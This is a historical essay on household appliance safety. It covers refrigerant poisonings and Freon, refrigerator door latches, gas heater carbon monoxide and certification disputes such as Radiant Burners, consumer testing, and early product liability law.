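Sellers treated the lack of smell as an advantage. In March 1923 a Cincinnati dealer advertised the methyl chloride in the Serv-el refrigerating system as "harmless, odorless and non-poisonous," as quoted in Cincinnati Magazine's *Refrigeration Was A Wonderful Invention When It Wasn’t Trying To Kill You*.

Manufacturers took the same position when a report blamed methyl chloride from a leaking refrigerator for two deaths in Danbury, Connecticut. Time magazine reported their view that it was "a wholly safe refrigerant", supported by American laboratory experiments and 25 years of use in the French Navy. The naval record was weaker evidence of safety in homes, because engineers looked after a ship's machinery, whereas a refrigerator in an apartment ran unattended while the family slept.

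Doctors had little information about methyl chloride either. Kegel, McNally and Pope (1929), in *Methyl Chloride Poisoning from Domestic Refrigerators*, noted that textbooks on poisons mentioned the gas briefly or left out its toxic effects. In 1876, though, a scientist named Eulenberg had reported that it made pigeons stagger and fall, and that they recovered promptly in fresh air. Three years later, a British Medical Association committee on anesthetics found only a mild narcotic effect. In March 1929 the U.S. Public Health Service published a bulletin on methyl chloride and three related gases, Sayers, Yant and colleagues' *Physiological response attending exposure to vapors of methyl bromide* (1929). Families who owned these refrigerators were unlikely to see the bulletin, which drew on work that the federal Bureau of Mines had done for Dow Chemical and the National Research Council.

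That July, Joseph Painter, his wife and their son died in their Chicago apartment after methyl chloride leaked from the refrigerator. They had evidently felt ill before going to bed and stayed conscious for some time, but were too weak to get up and let in air, according to *Deaths from Fumes* (1929), a cable from Chicago printed in the Nelson Evening Mail.

Kegel and colleagues counted 29 cases of poisoning, ten of them fatal. The cable reported "a score" of deaths, but it covered various makes of refrigerator and came out during the alarm, so the medical count is probably more reliable. Even that count must be incomplete, because a third of the known patients died, which suggests that doctors missed many milder cases. Many illnesses could have made one patient drowsy or dizzy, but several people falling ill together in the same rooms would have pointed to something in the air, which is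 probably how doctors came to suspect the refrigerators.

Leaks may have been worse in apartment houses. In many of them, a single compressor in the basement served every kitchen, so a leak in one apartment could release much more gas than a stand-alone refrigerator held. Cincinnati Magazine describes one such system with 86 refrigerators, though it probably used a different gas.

Arnold Kegel, the first author of the medical paper, was also Chicago's health commissioner. After the Painters died, he banned methyl chloride as a refrigerant, and thousands of refrigerators were expected to go out of use for a time, according to the cable. In the paper, published in the American Medical Association's journal in August, Kegel and his colleagues called for a fuller investigation of all the more or less toxic gases that manufacturers were putting into homes.

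The refrigerator companies appealed to the federal government. Later in August, the Public Health Service, the Bureau of Standards and the Bureau of Mines announced that household refrigeration was safe. They said that serious accidents had been few compared with the number of machines, and that improvements would probably reduce the small remaining hazard.

Ten deaths among 500,000 machines is one for every 50,000. But fewer than a quarter of those machines, or under 125,000, used anything other than sulfur dioxide, and ten deaths among them would be at least one for every 12,500. Both figures are rough, because the count of machines was two years old and the deaths came from a single city. Still, the average for all refrigerators understated the risk to a family whose refrigerator used methyl chloride. Science News' *Fatal Gas Used in Few Refrigerators* (1929), published four days before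 the cable about the Painters, had also reassured readers in its headline that the danger was limited to a few machines.

Ice companies had been warning people about refrigerants for years. They had an obvious interest in frightening people, but they were right that the chemicals were dangerous. In July 1926, the City Ice & Fuel Company published an advertisement complaining that the new machines depended on electricity and on a chemical, with "SULPHUR DIOXIDE OR METHYL CHLORIDE" printed in capitals. Cincinnati Magazine presents it as a response to the Chicago deaths, but those happened three years later. A later ice advertisement, The Southern Israelite's *Foods in Ice Refrigerators need no Gas Masks* (1933), was less direct. The gases in its text are only food odors, which it claimed would spoil the other food in an airtight refrigerator, but readers who remembered the poisonings could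 easily have thought the headline meant refrigerants.

### A warning smell and a new gas

One remedy was to give methyl chloride a smell. By 1930 the company behind the Serv-el, now called Servel, wanted a refrigerant people could smell, although it had once sold an odorless one. It and a manufacturer of methyl chloride asked the Bureau of Mines to investigate acrolein, a sharp-smelling substance from burning fat. Schrenk, Patty and Yant (1930), in *Acrolein as a Warning Agent for Detecting Leakage of Methyl Chloride*, described a trial in an apartment building whose shared refrigeration system contained methyl chloride with about 0.9 percent acrolein. They analyzed gas from representative refrigerators to estimate how much warning a leak would give. Acrolein might wake people in time, but the refrigerant was still as poisonous, and a smell could not help someone already too weak to stand.

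EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas* mistakenly traces the added smell to a methyl chloride explosion at a Cleveland hospital. The gas in the Cleveland Clinic disaster of May 1929, shortly before the Painters' deaths, came from burning X-ray film. *Cleveland Gas Horror* (Sun, Auckland, 1929) reported that an investigator had fallen ill after entering the film storage room.

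Frigidaire, a division of General Motors, used sulfur dioxide in its machines but wanted a refrigerant that needed no warning. Safety, previously the tenth requirement, was now among the first. Charles Kettering, who directed research at General Motors, recalled in his radio talk *Twice in a Lifetime* that the new gas must not burn, poison or irritate people, and that it should not be expensive.

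Kettering gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, an engineer who had helped to develop leaded gasoline. According to EBSCO, a misprint helped lead Midgley's chemists to compounds of carbon and fluorine. A reference book gave carbon tetrafluoride a boiling point of −15 degrees Celsius, about right for a refrigerant, but the true figure was nearly −128, far too low. The chemists settled on dichlorodifluoromethane, a compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that the companies later sold as Freon.

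The chemists put a guinea pig in a closed chamber with the gas, and it breathed and moved normally. A second batch killed another guinea pig almost at once. They traced the poison to an impurity in one of their ingredients and found that simple washing removed it. The compound's safety depended on how carefully a factory made it, as well as on its formula.

Midgley announced the gas in April 1930. The next month, Sayers, Yant and colleagues published the Bureau of Mines' early results in *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane* (1930). Midgley had suggested the study and Frigidaire cooperated in it, so it was not independent of the manufacturer. The companies had also chosen the gas for sale before the Bureau finished working out what exposure would kill animals and how people responded to concentrations it thought safe. Even so, this was a clear improvement on the handling of methyl chloride,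 which had been in kitchens for years before doctors called for a proper investigation. A later Bureau report, Yant's *Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane* (1932), called Freon's toxicity "remarkably low" and examined a second gas of the same family.

General Motors and the chemical company Du Pont set up Kinetic Chemicals to make Freon. According to EBSCO, most of the other large refrigerator manufacturers were buying it within a year. Selling the gas to competitors was good business, and it spread the safer design quickly.

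### What the guinea pigs could show

Underwriters' Laboratories compared Freon with the older gases and published its results in 1933. *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, a later review in a journal for cosmetic chemists, describes the method. The engineers exposed groups of 12 guinea pigs to a series of concentrations of each gas. They removed three animals at a time, if still alive, after five minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. Over the next two to ten days, they watched them for signs of harm or examined their organs.

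The results of this and later work became a scale on which a higher number means a less poisonous gas:

| Class | Effect on guinea pigs | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1% of the air for 5 minutes | Sulfur dioxide |
| 2 | The same at 0.5–1% for 30 minutes | Ammonia |
| 3 | The same at 2–2.5% for 1 hour | Chloroform, carbon tetrachloride |
| 4 | The same at 2–2.5% for 2 hours | Methyl chloride |
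| 5 | Less toxic than class 4, more toxic than class 6 | Carbon dioxide, propane, butane |
| 6 | No injury at 20% for 2 hours | Freon |

By a rough calculation, one pound of sulfur dioxide in a closed room ten feet square and eight feet high would make up about three-quarters of 1 percent of the air, which is in the class 1 range. In the same room, it would take a little over two pounds of methyl chloride to reach 2 percent, and about 50 pounds of Freon to reach 20 percent, far more than any kitchen refrigerator held.

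Methyl chloride ranks as less toxic than both ammonia and sulfur dioxide on the scale, even though it had killed people in Chicago. The animal results may have been accurate, but the test conditions differed from those in a home. The guinea pigs were shut in a test chamber, whereas a person who smells sulfur dioxide can usually leave. The engineers had designed the tests for short, heavy exposures of householders, repairmen and firefighters. The longest test lasted two hours, but a family might breathe leaking gas all night. A manufacturer who read only the class numbers might have replaced sulfur dioxide with methyl chloride and made a sleeping family less safe.

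Freon's lack of smell hardly mattered because it passed at such a high concentration. But the scale covered only the danger of breathing a gas, so propane and butane did fairly well on it despite being highly flammable. It also left out the poisonous gases that Freon can form when it breaks down in a flame.

In 1932 the New York Fire Department's Board of Hazardous Trades held a hearing on how to classify and regulate the new gas, Freon. The 374-page *In the matter of the hearing relative to proposed classification* (Williams and Kenlon, 1932) sets out its hazards in a dispute with Kinetic Chemicals. Williams was a consulting engineer for Servel, a competitor, so he was hardly neutral, but he had good reason to look for faults that the seller would leave out.

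With classes like the Laboratories', officials could write codes that allowed safer gases more freely and limited more dangerous ones. This gave builders a reason to prefer Freon, especially in large systems. By 1943 the American Standards Association had a safety code for refrigeration, and some cities had rules of their own. The codes and rules still mattered because wartime restrictions had made Freon scarce. Buensod and Waterfill (1943), in *Sensible use of Refrigerants under the Emergency Now Confronting the Industry*, expected installers of cooling systems to go back to methyl chloride and urged them to follow the codes' precautions.

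### The cost to the ozone layer

Freon hardly reacts with anything, which made it safe in a kitchen but also lets escaped gas last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. There, strong ultraviolet light from the sun breaks it apart, releasing chlorine atoms that destroy ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, the year production of this one gas peaked at 473,000 tons.

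By then companies had also put Freon into spray cans, which release the gas with each use, and into plastic foam. The United States banned gases of this family as spray-can propellants in 1978, and the major industrial countries later agreed to stop making those that damage the ozone layer.

The Laboratories could not have discovered the ozone damage by running the same tests more carefully. Exposing a guinea pig to Freon for two hours can show whether the gas harms the animal directly. The ozone damage happened miles above the ground and came from gas that millions of people released over decades, though no single leak mattered much. To find it, someone would have had to ask where the gas went after it left the room, and a test for poisoning gave nobody a reason to ask. A very stable gas was also likely to do well in such a test, so the property that later caused the damage counted in Freon's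 favor.

Underwriters Laboratories explains in *Revisiting Flammable Refrigerants* that safety engineers had largely stopped worrying about leaks, except in fires, because the usual gases neither burned nor poisoned people in the amounts used. In the search for replacements for those gases, manufacturers have returned to isobutane, which a few used in 1927 and which is now in many household refrigerators. Isobutane is flammable, so engineers again have to consider what happens if it leaks.

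### The door that would not open

Refrigerators could also suffocate children. Before 1956 they typically had latches that opened only from the outside, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Helping to Prevent Child Entrapment in Household Refrigerators* (2022). A child who climbed in while playing and pulled the door shut could not get out, and the tight seal kept out fresh air.

Congress addressed this hazard in the Refrigerator Safety Act of August 2, 1956. Its main provision, printed in the U.S. Code as *Prohibition against transportation of refrigerators without safety devices*, makes it illegal to ship a new household refrigerator across state lines unless it has a device, meeting a federal standard, that lets someone open the door from the inside. Violating the law is a misdemeanor.

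The law let manufacturers choose the mechanism. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Devices to Permit the Opening of Household Refrigerator Doors* (2014) defines the device as any mechanism or means of opening the door from inside. A door that opens when a child pushes on it qualifies, so a manufacturer can replace the latch with a magnetic seal. Manufacturers also had time to redesign their doors. According to the notes to the U.S. Code (2010), the ban took effect one year and 90 days after the government published the first standard, which was the end of October 1957 at the earliest.

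Replacing the poisonous gas did not take a national law as the door did, even though the door was the easier engineering problem and required no new chemical or tests on guinea pigs. This was probably because customers would pay for a safer gas. A leaking refrigerator threatened the family that had bought it, and the ice companies were eager to remind customers of that. A manufacturer could therefore hope to sell more refrigerators by using a safer gas, and General Motors and Du Pont could also sell Freon to other manufacturers.

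A latch that opened from the inside was harder to sell. A child could climb more easily into an empty refrigerator that its owner had stored or thrown away than into one full of shelves and food. By then the manufacturer had been paid, and the child's family might never have owned the refrigerator. Few buyers would pay extra to prevent an accident in somebody else's yard fifteen years later. A law that applied to every manufacturer meant that none had to add the cost while its competitors did not.

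Chicago's ban and the refrigeration codes also pushed manufacturers away from the dangerous gases, so the contrast is only partial. But a national ban on methyl chloride in 1929 would have left them with worse choices than the 1956 law did. Carbon dioxide needed heavy, high-pressure equipment, and sulfur dioxide was more poisonous, though easier to notice. Only Freon, a year later, made it practical to give up all the poisonous gases.

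The 1956 law did not cover refrigerators already in people's homes. The latches on these became more dangerous as the machines wore out and owners emptied them and put them outside.

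## Making approval hard to avoid

The dealers at the Brooklyn auction in 1922 still bid for the unlisted receptacles, though at a much lower price, so the receptacles could still end up in the house of someone short of money. To keep them out of homes, someone had to refuse to install, stock or supply them.

### Codes, inspectors and shops

The electrical code began as a recommendation. According to a note in the 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code*, the delegates had voted to recommend the rules to their own associations. The rules became binding only where a city or state adopted them. Later writers of private codes expected governments to adopt their work. *Setting Safety Standards* (Cheit, 1990), a comparison of private and government standards, notes that such codes refer repeatedly to "the authority having jurisdiction", a phrase that fits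 whichever official a town puts in charge. By the time Cheit wrote, the electrical code had the force of law in most of the United States.

A code can also turn product standards into law. One model code for houses required any gas room heater without a flue to meet the gas industry's standard for such heaters. A town that adopted the code also adopted the heater standard, which the council members who voted for the code had probably never seen.

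Inspectors relied on labels because they could not run a laboratory test in somebody's cellar. Cheit sums up the practice as "No label, no approval." Checking for a label was quick, and it spared officials from defending their own opinion of a new machine. But inspectors had no control over appliances a family bought after the visit.

Large stores helped make approval hard to avoid. J. C. Penney, a department store chain, wrote private safety standards into its purchase orders. According to Cheit, people who worked with standards liked to say that no electric appliance could be marketed in the United States without a listing from Underwriters' Laboratories. That was probably an exaggeration, since a small shop could stock what it liked. But a manufacturer who needed large orders could hardly do without the listing.

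### Carbon monoxide in Baltimore

Gas appliances need a connection to the gas main, so gas companies could stop people from using dangerous ones. In the early 1920s, the companies also had a strong reason to do so.

In the winter of 1922–23, Baltimore newspapers reported poisonings from gas appliances almost daily. On Christmas Day, two people were found dead in a closed bedroom with a gas heater. The coroner thought the heater was in good condition, and suspicion fell on the quality of the gas. The mayor ordered an investigation. *Causes of Some Accidents from Gas Appliances* (Brumbaugh, 1926) describes the Bureau of Standards' part in it. The investigators studied 18 cases, in which five people died and 48 others fell ill, including 13 who were unconscious when help came.

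Gas that burns completely turns into carbon dioxide and water. If the flame gets too little oxygen, or cools too soon, some of the gas turns into carbon monoxide. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and it takes the place of oxygen in the blood. A physician whom Brumbaugh quotes estimated that air containing 0.2 percent of it would kill a man in four or five hours. In a closed bedroom ten feet square and eight feet high, that is only 1.6 cubic feet, or about 12 gallons.

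The investigators found no evidence that the city's gas was to blame. Three of the five people who died were asleep in closed bedrooms, with heaters that gave off large amounts of carbon monoxide even in fresh air. The other two died when a rubber tube or its connection came loose and unburned gas escaped. Eight water heaters, six room heaters and five cooking stoves had produced carbon monoxide because of bad design or installation, dirt, or careless use. Earlier that winter, someone had died after a cap was put over a water heater's vent to "trap the heat".

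Baltimore's gas company sold about three times as much gas in 1923 as in 1916. Demand for appliances had drawn in new manufacturers. According to Brumbaugh, many of them knew little about combustion and could find hardly anything published about it. He recommended flues and inspections, but also wanted someone to prevent the sale and installation of appliances that could not burn gas safely under a reasonable range of conditions.

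### The gas companies' pledge

The American Gas Association opened a testing laboratory in Cleveland in 1925. According to the history *AGA Laboratories helped set standards for gas appliances*, gas companies paid to set it up and manufacturers supplied much of the testing equipment. Soon afterwards, the gas companies pledged to buy and sell only approved ranges, space heaters and tubing, and many manufacturers agreed to make only approved products.

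Ranges, space heaters and tubing accounted for all five of the Baltimore deaths. The pledge, as the history describes it, did not mention water heaters, although they were the most common source of carbon monoxide in Brumbaugh's cases.

Even if a seller promised to sell only approved heaters, a family could still buy an unapproved one elsewhere. To prevent this, the gas company had to refuse to connect unapproved heaters. Cheit found that by the 1980s gas companies generally would not install or service an appliance without the association's certification.

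There is a good case for such a refusal. A buyer cannot see or smell carbon monoxide, so customers won't learn that a heater is bad until it has hurt someone. The person hurt may also not be the buyer. In one of the Baltimore cases, 12 people fell ill because of appliances that were not in the same room. But a gas company's refusal is just as effective against a safe heater that competitors want to see fail.

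### Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas

Radiant Burners, a small company in Lombard, Illinois, made gas furnaces and conversion burners with ceramic parts where its competitors used metal. It submitted its burner twice to the association, which rejected it both times. In July 1957 the company sued the association and several of its members. In the complaint, Radiant Burners (1957) alleged that the tests were not based on "valid, unvarying, objective standards" and that the association decided arbitrarily who had passed.

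Radiant Burners' *Petitioner's Brief on the Merits* (1960) sets out the company's full claim. The company said its burner used half as much gas as its competitors' and could not explode, because ceramic does not corrode and clog. Representatives of competing manufacturers sat on the committee that decided on approval. Gas companies then refused to supply gas for unapproved burners, steered customers away from them and would not display them in their offices. The company also accused the association and the gas companies of threatening to take away dealers' certification and of getting towns to pass ordinances against unapproved burners. It called the seal "no less than a license to compete". It argued that the government, rather than a group that included its rivals, should protect the public from bad burners if such protection was needed.

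The American Gas Association (1960) pointed out in its answer that Radiant Burners had never claimed to meet the standard. Every burner the association approved was metal, and this one was ceramic, so it had applied the same rule to everyone. The law required the owner of a certification mark to control its use and not to discriminate, but did not require the standard to be the best possible one. The association sold neither gas nor burners. A gas company that honestly doubted a burner was safe could decline to connect it, and local regulators could review that decision. Milwaukee's ordinance allowed burners "approved by AGA or equal", and the association inferred that the gas company there had judged this burner not to be equal.

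Much of this was reasonable, but the association also wrote that burners should be judged in "the marketplace", and customers could not judge a burner that the gas company would not supply. The metal requirement was also a rule about construction, so it would have kept out a ceramic burner even if tests had shown it to be as safe as a metal one.

Two lower courts dismissed the case without a trial. The second, a federal appeals court, did so partly because the company had not shown enough harm to the public. In January 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co* (1961) and sent the case back. The justices relied on *Klor's*, a 1959 case about a San Francisco shop, in which the Court had ruled that a group boycott was illegal even if its victim was a single merchant too small to matter to the economy. They singled out the "conspiratorial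 refusal" to provide gas.

At this stage the Court had to assume that the company's allegations were true, and it ruled only that the alleged conduct would break the law. It did not find that the burner was safe, that the tests were unfair or that anyone had conspired. The case then moved slowly. By the time of *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962), the company was suing many more gas companies, and in December 1963, more than six years after the complaint, the parties were back at the Supreme Court. A small manufacturer could easily go out of business in that time.

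### What the ruling meant for people who write standards

After 1961 a standards body could still test a burner and refuse to approve it. But if it agreed with others to shut the burner out, it risked a lawsuit that would not be dismissed at the start just because the purpose was safety. If the manufacturer won, the defendants would owe three times its losses. Each gas company still had good reasons to refuse uncertified appliances on its own, and by Cheit's account most continued to do so.

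Organizations that wrote standards therefore had a reason to make their decisions both fair and visibly so. By the 1980s most had rules that let outsiders comment, and many allowed appeals. The committee that approved the gas appliance standards had about 35 members, including people from insurers, Consumers Union and the government. But nine came from the American Gas Association and nine from the manufacturers' association, so the industry had about half the seats.

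The rules also had to restrain volunteers. Cheit describes how the American Society of Mechanical Engineers lost an antitrust case over a "blatantly anticompetitive" interpretation of its boiler code. The society argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted in bad faith, but the Supreme Court upheld a $9.5 million judgment against it.

A fair procedure can still reach the wrong conclusion about whether a machine is safe. The American National Standards Institute, which approves standards that other groups write, mainly checks whether those groups followed the proper steps, and an antitrust court considers whether companies conspired. Neither is well placed to judge whether a ceramic burner is as safe as a metal one.

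An earlier dispute, over refillable fuses, had gone to people who could answer that kind of question. A cartridge fuse is a tube with a metal strip inside. When the strip melted, the owner of an ordinary fuse threw the whole fuse away, but the Economy Fuse and Manufacturing Company sold one that the owner could refill with a new strip. Refilling saved money, but an owner might put in too heavy a strip or reuse a damaged tube. The company's dispute with Underwriters' Laboratories went to a board of five referees for the Bureau of Standards. Their 199-page report, *Investigation of cartridge-inclosed fuses* (Brooks, Canada and colleagues, 1916), compared the fire and accident hazard of the Economy fuse with that of fuses the Laboratories had approved.

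That was a sensible comparison, because a new fuse should not have to be perfectly safe if the approved ones are not. The referees also did not sell fuses or pay for fire damage. Another manufacturer eventually advertised refillable fuses as fully approved by the Laboratories, so the type was not permanently excluded. Such a review takes time and skilled staff, but it would have been much better for the Radiant Burner than six years of litigation.

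### One heater under two sets of rules

Cheit's study of gas space heaters shows that a standard can be hard to avoid and still miss the main danger. The heaters were unvented, so they released their fumes into the room. They were cheap to buy and run, and many poor families in the South relied on them. Columbus, Ohio, banned them in 1958, and several states followed.

The gas industry published its first separate standard for unvented heaters in 1962. The standard required a carbon monoxide test, but only with the heater clean and properly adjusted, when it seldom produced much of the gas. It did not require a warning to ventilate the room. To see whether a heater might set clothing on fire, testers held a piece of ordinary office paper in front of it for ten seconds. The committee looked into clothing fires several times between 1953 and 1970 but did not change the test.

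Many gas companies disliked these heaters but could keep them out of their own areas by refusing to connect them. They had little reason to fight the heaters in the committee, so their representatives abstained. The power to refuse supply protected some customers, but it also removed the most useful critics from the discussion of the standard.

The standard did become stricter. Between 1960 and 1980 the committee added automatic ignition, better shielding and lower surface temperatures, and testers later used terry cloth instead of paper. A small bathroom heater linked to many injuries could not meet the new rules and disappeared. Cheit writes that these changes more than tripled the average price, from about $50 to $180. If those figures aren't adjusted for inflation, most of the increase was inflation, since consumer prices in 1980 were about 2.8 times their 1960 level.

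Carbon monoxide remained a danger, and in 1978 the CPSC, the federal consumer safety agency, proposed banning unvented gas heaters. Its *Commission Proposes Ban On Unvented Gas Space Heaters* linked the heaters to at least 60 deaths since 1973. The agency also used an estimate of 70 deaths a year, whose origin Cheit could not trace. The first figure works out to far fewer deaths a year, but it counted only known cases and must have missed some.

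At the hearings, the French manufacturer Sourdillion offered an alternative to a ban. Its oxygen depletion sensor was a small pilot flame, adjusted to burn steadily in normal air. As oxygen ran low, the flame lifted off its burner and the heater shut down. The device had been on sale in Europe since 1961. The American Gas Association's laboratory had written only an optional requirement for it.

Manufacturers had several reasons to oppose making the sensor compulsory. Only one company sold it, and dust could make it less reliable. Many manufacturers also blamed carbon monoxide poisoning on customers for not opening a window. Cheit thinks fear of lawsuits mattered most. A jury might blame the victim if someone died in a closed room, but it would blame the manufacturer if a safety device had failed.

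The American standard required the sensor to shut the heater off when oxygen fell to 18 percent of the air, from a normal level of about 21 percent. In tests by the National Bureau of Standards, the sensors shut the heaters off a little earlier, when carbon monoxide was between 7 and 98 parts per million. The highest of these levels was about a twentieth of what Brumbaugh's physician thought would kill in a few hours. But the sensor measured only oxygen, and the heaters in the Baltimore bedrooms had produced carbon monoxide in normal air, so a sensor might have acted too late to save the people sleeping there.

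The industry committee agreed to require the sensor once a suitable one was available, without saying when that would be. The CPSC dropped the ban and copied the requirement into a federal rule with a deadline. Within a few years every new unvented gas heater had a sensor. Several of the association's staff told Cheit privately that the laboratory would never have required it without the government. He thought the rule had probably saved lives, but the records were too poor to show how many.

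The federal rule overrode local bans, so towns that had banned the heaters would have had to allow them. More than two dozen places asked to be exempt, while two manufacturers wanted to keep the rule because it opened those markets to them. The agency voted in 1983 to withdraw the rule, leaving the industry's voluntary standard in place. In CPSC's *Commission Votes On Safety Standard*, Commissioner Sam Zagoria argued that the voluntary standard was now stricter than the federal one, just as likely to be followed, and cheaper to enforce.

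Cheit concluded that private standards were not always lax. The gas industry's standard covered burns, explosions and sharp edges, which the federal rule did not, and the committee kept revising it. The government was more willing than the industry to protect people from their own mistakes and to set a deadline for new technology.

A legal requirement was not always harder to avoid than a private one. Cheit found that about 80 percent of new wood stove models were certified to the Underwriters' Laboratories standard around 1980, while compliance with a later federal labeling rule reached about 70 percent at best. The federal agency had trouble reaching the many small family firms that made stoves.

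### Canada and Europe

Other countries divided the work differently between governments, engineers and manufacturers.

| Place | Date | What was required | Who decided whether a product passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Electrical code in 1927, national approval service from 1940 | Approval, under provincial law | The Canadian Standards Association |
| Germany | Testing station from 1920 | No legal duty to carry the VDE mark, though buyers looked for it | The VDE, the electrical engineers' association |
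| Britain, oil heaters | Oil Burners (Standards) Act 1960 | Compliance with government regulations | Ministers set the rules and courts enforced them |
| Britain, electrical appliances | Approvals board from about 1960 | No legal duty to carry the board's mark | The British Electrical Approvals Board |
| European Economic Community | Low Voltage Directive, 1973 | Equipment had to be safe, with no compulsory outside test | The manufacturer first, national authorities afterwards |

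Canada came closest to closing the gap that American inspectors left, because its provinces could require approval for plug-in appliances as well as wiring. But compulsory approval did not guarantee a strict standard. Design Stories describes a Canadian desk fan with metal blades behind a cage about as open as those on American fans thirty years earlier, and infers that the rules were still lenient. Canada's standard for fans dates only from 1959.

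Britain passed a law on oil heaters, which had caused fatal fires, but relied on a voluntary approval mark for most electrical appliances. A law aimed at one product can be strict about a known danger, but Parliament has to notice the danger first, usually because people have died.

The 1973 directive was meant instead to remove barriers to trade. Each country's tests and marks could keep out its neighbors' goods, even when nobody intended it. Under the directive, a country had to admit electrical equipment that met the common safety requirements. A mark from a body such as the VDE counted as evidence that equipment met them, but a manufacturer could also use its own declaration. The CE mark later became the usual sign that equipment met the requirements, and manufacturers of most household electrical goods apply it themselves.

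Self-declaration is cheap, and it gives rivals on a committee no way to block a new design, but it depends on manufacturers knowing whether their products are safe. About half the products that Underwriters' Laboratories tested in the early 1920s failed, and their makers had presumably expected them to pass. Modern firms probably judge more accurately because they can consult published standards and have better laboratories of their own, but officials still have to find the unsafe goods after they reach the shops.

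The directive also addressed the practice Radiant Burners had sued over. Member states had to make sure that electricity suppliers did not impose stricter safety requirements of their own before connecting a customer's equipment.

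## Consumer tests, lawsuits and safety laws

Insurers, manufacturers and gas companies made most of the early decisions about which appliances were safe enough to sell, and users had little say. A woman choosing an iron could not ask Underwriters' Laboratories to test it. If the iron injured her, she usually had no claim against the company that made it. During the twentieth century, independent groups began publishing tests, and judges began letting injured users sue manufacturers. In 1972 Congress created an agency that could take dangerous products off the market.

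Buyers had always been able to refuse a product, and ETHW's *Electricity and the Housewife* notes that many appliances failed because housewives did not find them useful, even though they worked. A family could tell within a week whether a corn popper was worth having, but not whether its insulation would last.

### Seals and ratings

Good Housekeeping magazine, an early source of advice, opened an Experiment Station in 1900, began testing household goods in 1902 and introduced its Seal in 1909 (Strach and Russell, 2003, *The Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval*). Manufacturers paid for the tests. The magazine accepted advertisements only for products that had passed, and promised readers their money back if an advertised product disappointed them. In the first year it reportedly turned away $196,000 of the $240,000 in advertising offered. A product could earn the Seal without being advertised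 in the magazine.

In August 1939 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, accused Good Housekeeping's publisher of misleading readers. Its examples included a medicine advertised as destroying the "pimple germ" in sixty seconds. Two of the leading witnesses came from rival magazines that advertised some of the same products. After 21 months, according to Time's *Tested & Not Approved*, the commission ordered Good Housekeeping to change how it used its "Tested and Approved" seals. The magazine's guarantee had covered only how a product was built and what it contained, but readers had been led to think the magazine vouched for everything in the advertisement.

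Good Housekeeping dropped the words "tested and approved" from its Seal and promised a replacement or refund instead. It also stopped giving the Seal to products not advertised in its pages. The new wording was more honest, but the Seal became less useful as a sign of safety. A refund on a two-dollar toaster does little for someone whose hands it burned, and a good toaster could no longer get the Seal unless it was advertised in the magazine.

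Consumers' Research, founded in 1929, tested products for its subscribers. Some of its employees went on strike in 1935, and the archival database SNAC reports that the board believed communists were leading the strikers. The strike failed, and the dismissed strikers and their supporters set up Consumers Union, which was chartered in February 1936, according to Consumer Reports' *90 Years of Impact*. The new organization refused commercial support, according to the encyclopedia entry *Consumer Reports*, and at first it could not afford to buy expensive products to test.

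Consumers Union bought its samples in ordinary shops, so manufacturers could not pick good ones to send. It also named the brands and models that failed, whereas Underwriters' Laboratories reported failures only to the maker. Its lowest rating was "Not Acceptable", which Consumers Union (1938) defined as not worth buying at any price.

In August 1950 the magazine rated two Knapp-Monarch food mixers Not Acceptable for a severe shock hazard, according to *Consumer Reports Library*, a discussion among appliance collectors. In 1956 it gave three toasters the same rating because they shocked people, according to Consumer Reports (2009). The magazine could not order manufacturers to change their products, so Knapp-Monarch was free to keep selling its mixers. It is unclear whether the company altered them.

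The tests also showed progress. In December 1945, as irons were returning to the shops after the war, Consumers Union's *Your Dollar* reported on seven brands. All of them had temperature regulators, the feature that New Zealand's fire underwriters had wished for in 1922. Only one, the Steam-O-Matic, posed a shock hazard. Readers could easily avoid that iron, but the report did not protect people who never saw it.

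In Britain, users had some influence through the Electrical Association for Women, which the engineer Caroline Haslett directed from its start in 1924. It taught women how to use electricity and told the industry what they wanted. It also promoted electricity and worked closely with the companies that sold it, so it was less independent than Consumers Union. During the Second World War, Haslett sat on a committee that planned the wiring of postwar homes, and she pressed for sockets that would be safe for small children. The British standard of 1947 put shutters over the live holes. The shutters opened only when the longer earth pin of a plug went in, so they protected children even if the parents had read no advice about electricity.

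Independent testers sometimes heard from people who had already suffered a loss. Duke University Libraries (2023) describes a letter that a San Francisco lawyer sent to Consumers Union in June 1970. His client, an insurance company, wanted help recovering $11,000 after a Sears color television allegedly caught fire or exploded at night while switched off. By then, such a claim was much easier to win than fifty years earlier.

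### How users gained a claim against the manufacturer

Someone who bought an appliance in 1900 had a contract with the shop but not with the manufacturer. Under a rule called *privity*, a careless manufacturer generally owed nothing to people it had no contract with. English judges had applied the rule in 1842 to a coach driver who was hurt when his coach broke down, partly because they feared endless lawsuits. The buyer could sue the shop, but the shop might have little money, and it had no contract with the buyer's wife or guests.

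American courts made exceptions for things that were dangerous by nature, such as poison. In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), New York's highest court turned these exceptions into a general rule. Donald MacPherson was thrown out of his car when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and could have found the defect by inspecting it. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer who had bought the car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo rejected this argument because the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car.

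Cardozo ruled that a manufacturer had to make a product carefully if it was reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made and the manufacturer knew that people other than the buyer would use it without testing it. He relied partly on a case about a coffee urn that had exploded in a restaurant. The same reasoning covered electric irons. But injured users still had to prove the manufacturer's carelessness, and most of the evidence was inside the factory.

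This difficulty came up in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle exploded in the hand of a California waitress, Gladys Escola. She could not show what the bottler had done wrong. Most of the judges let the jury infer carelessness, because sound bottles do not normally explode when handled gently. Justice Roger Traynor agreed she should win but wanted to drop the question of carelessness. He thought juries were already holding careful companies liable while pretending to find fault, and that the court should say so.

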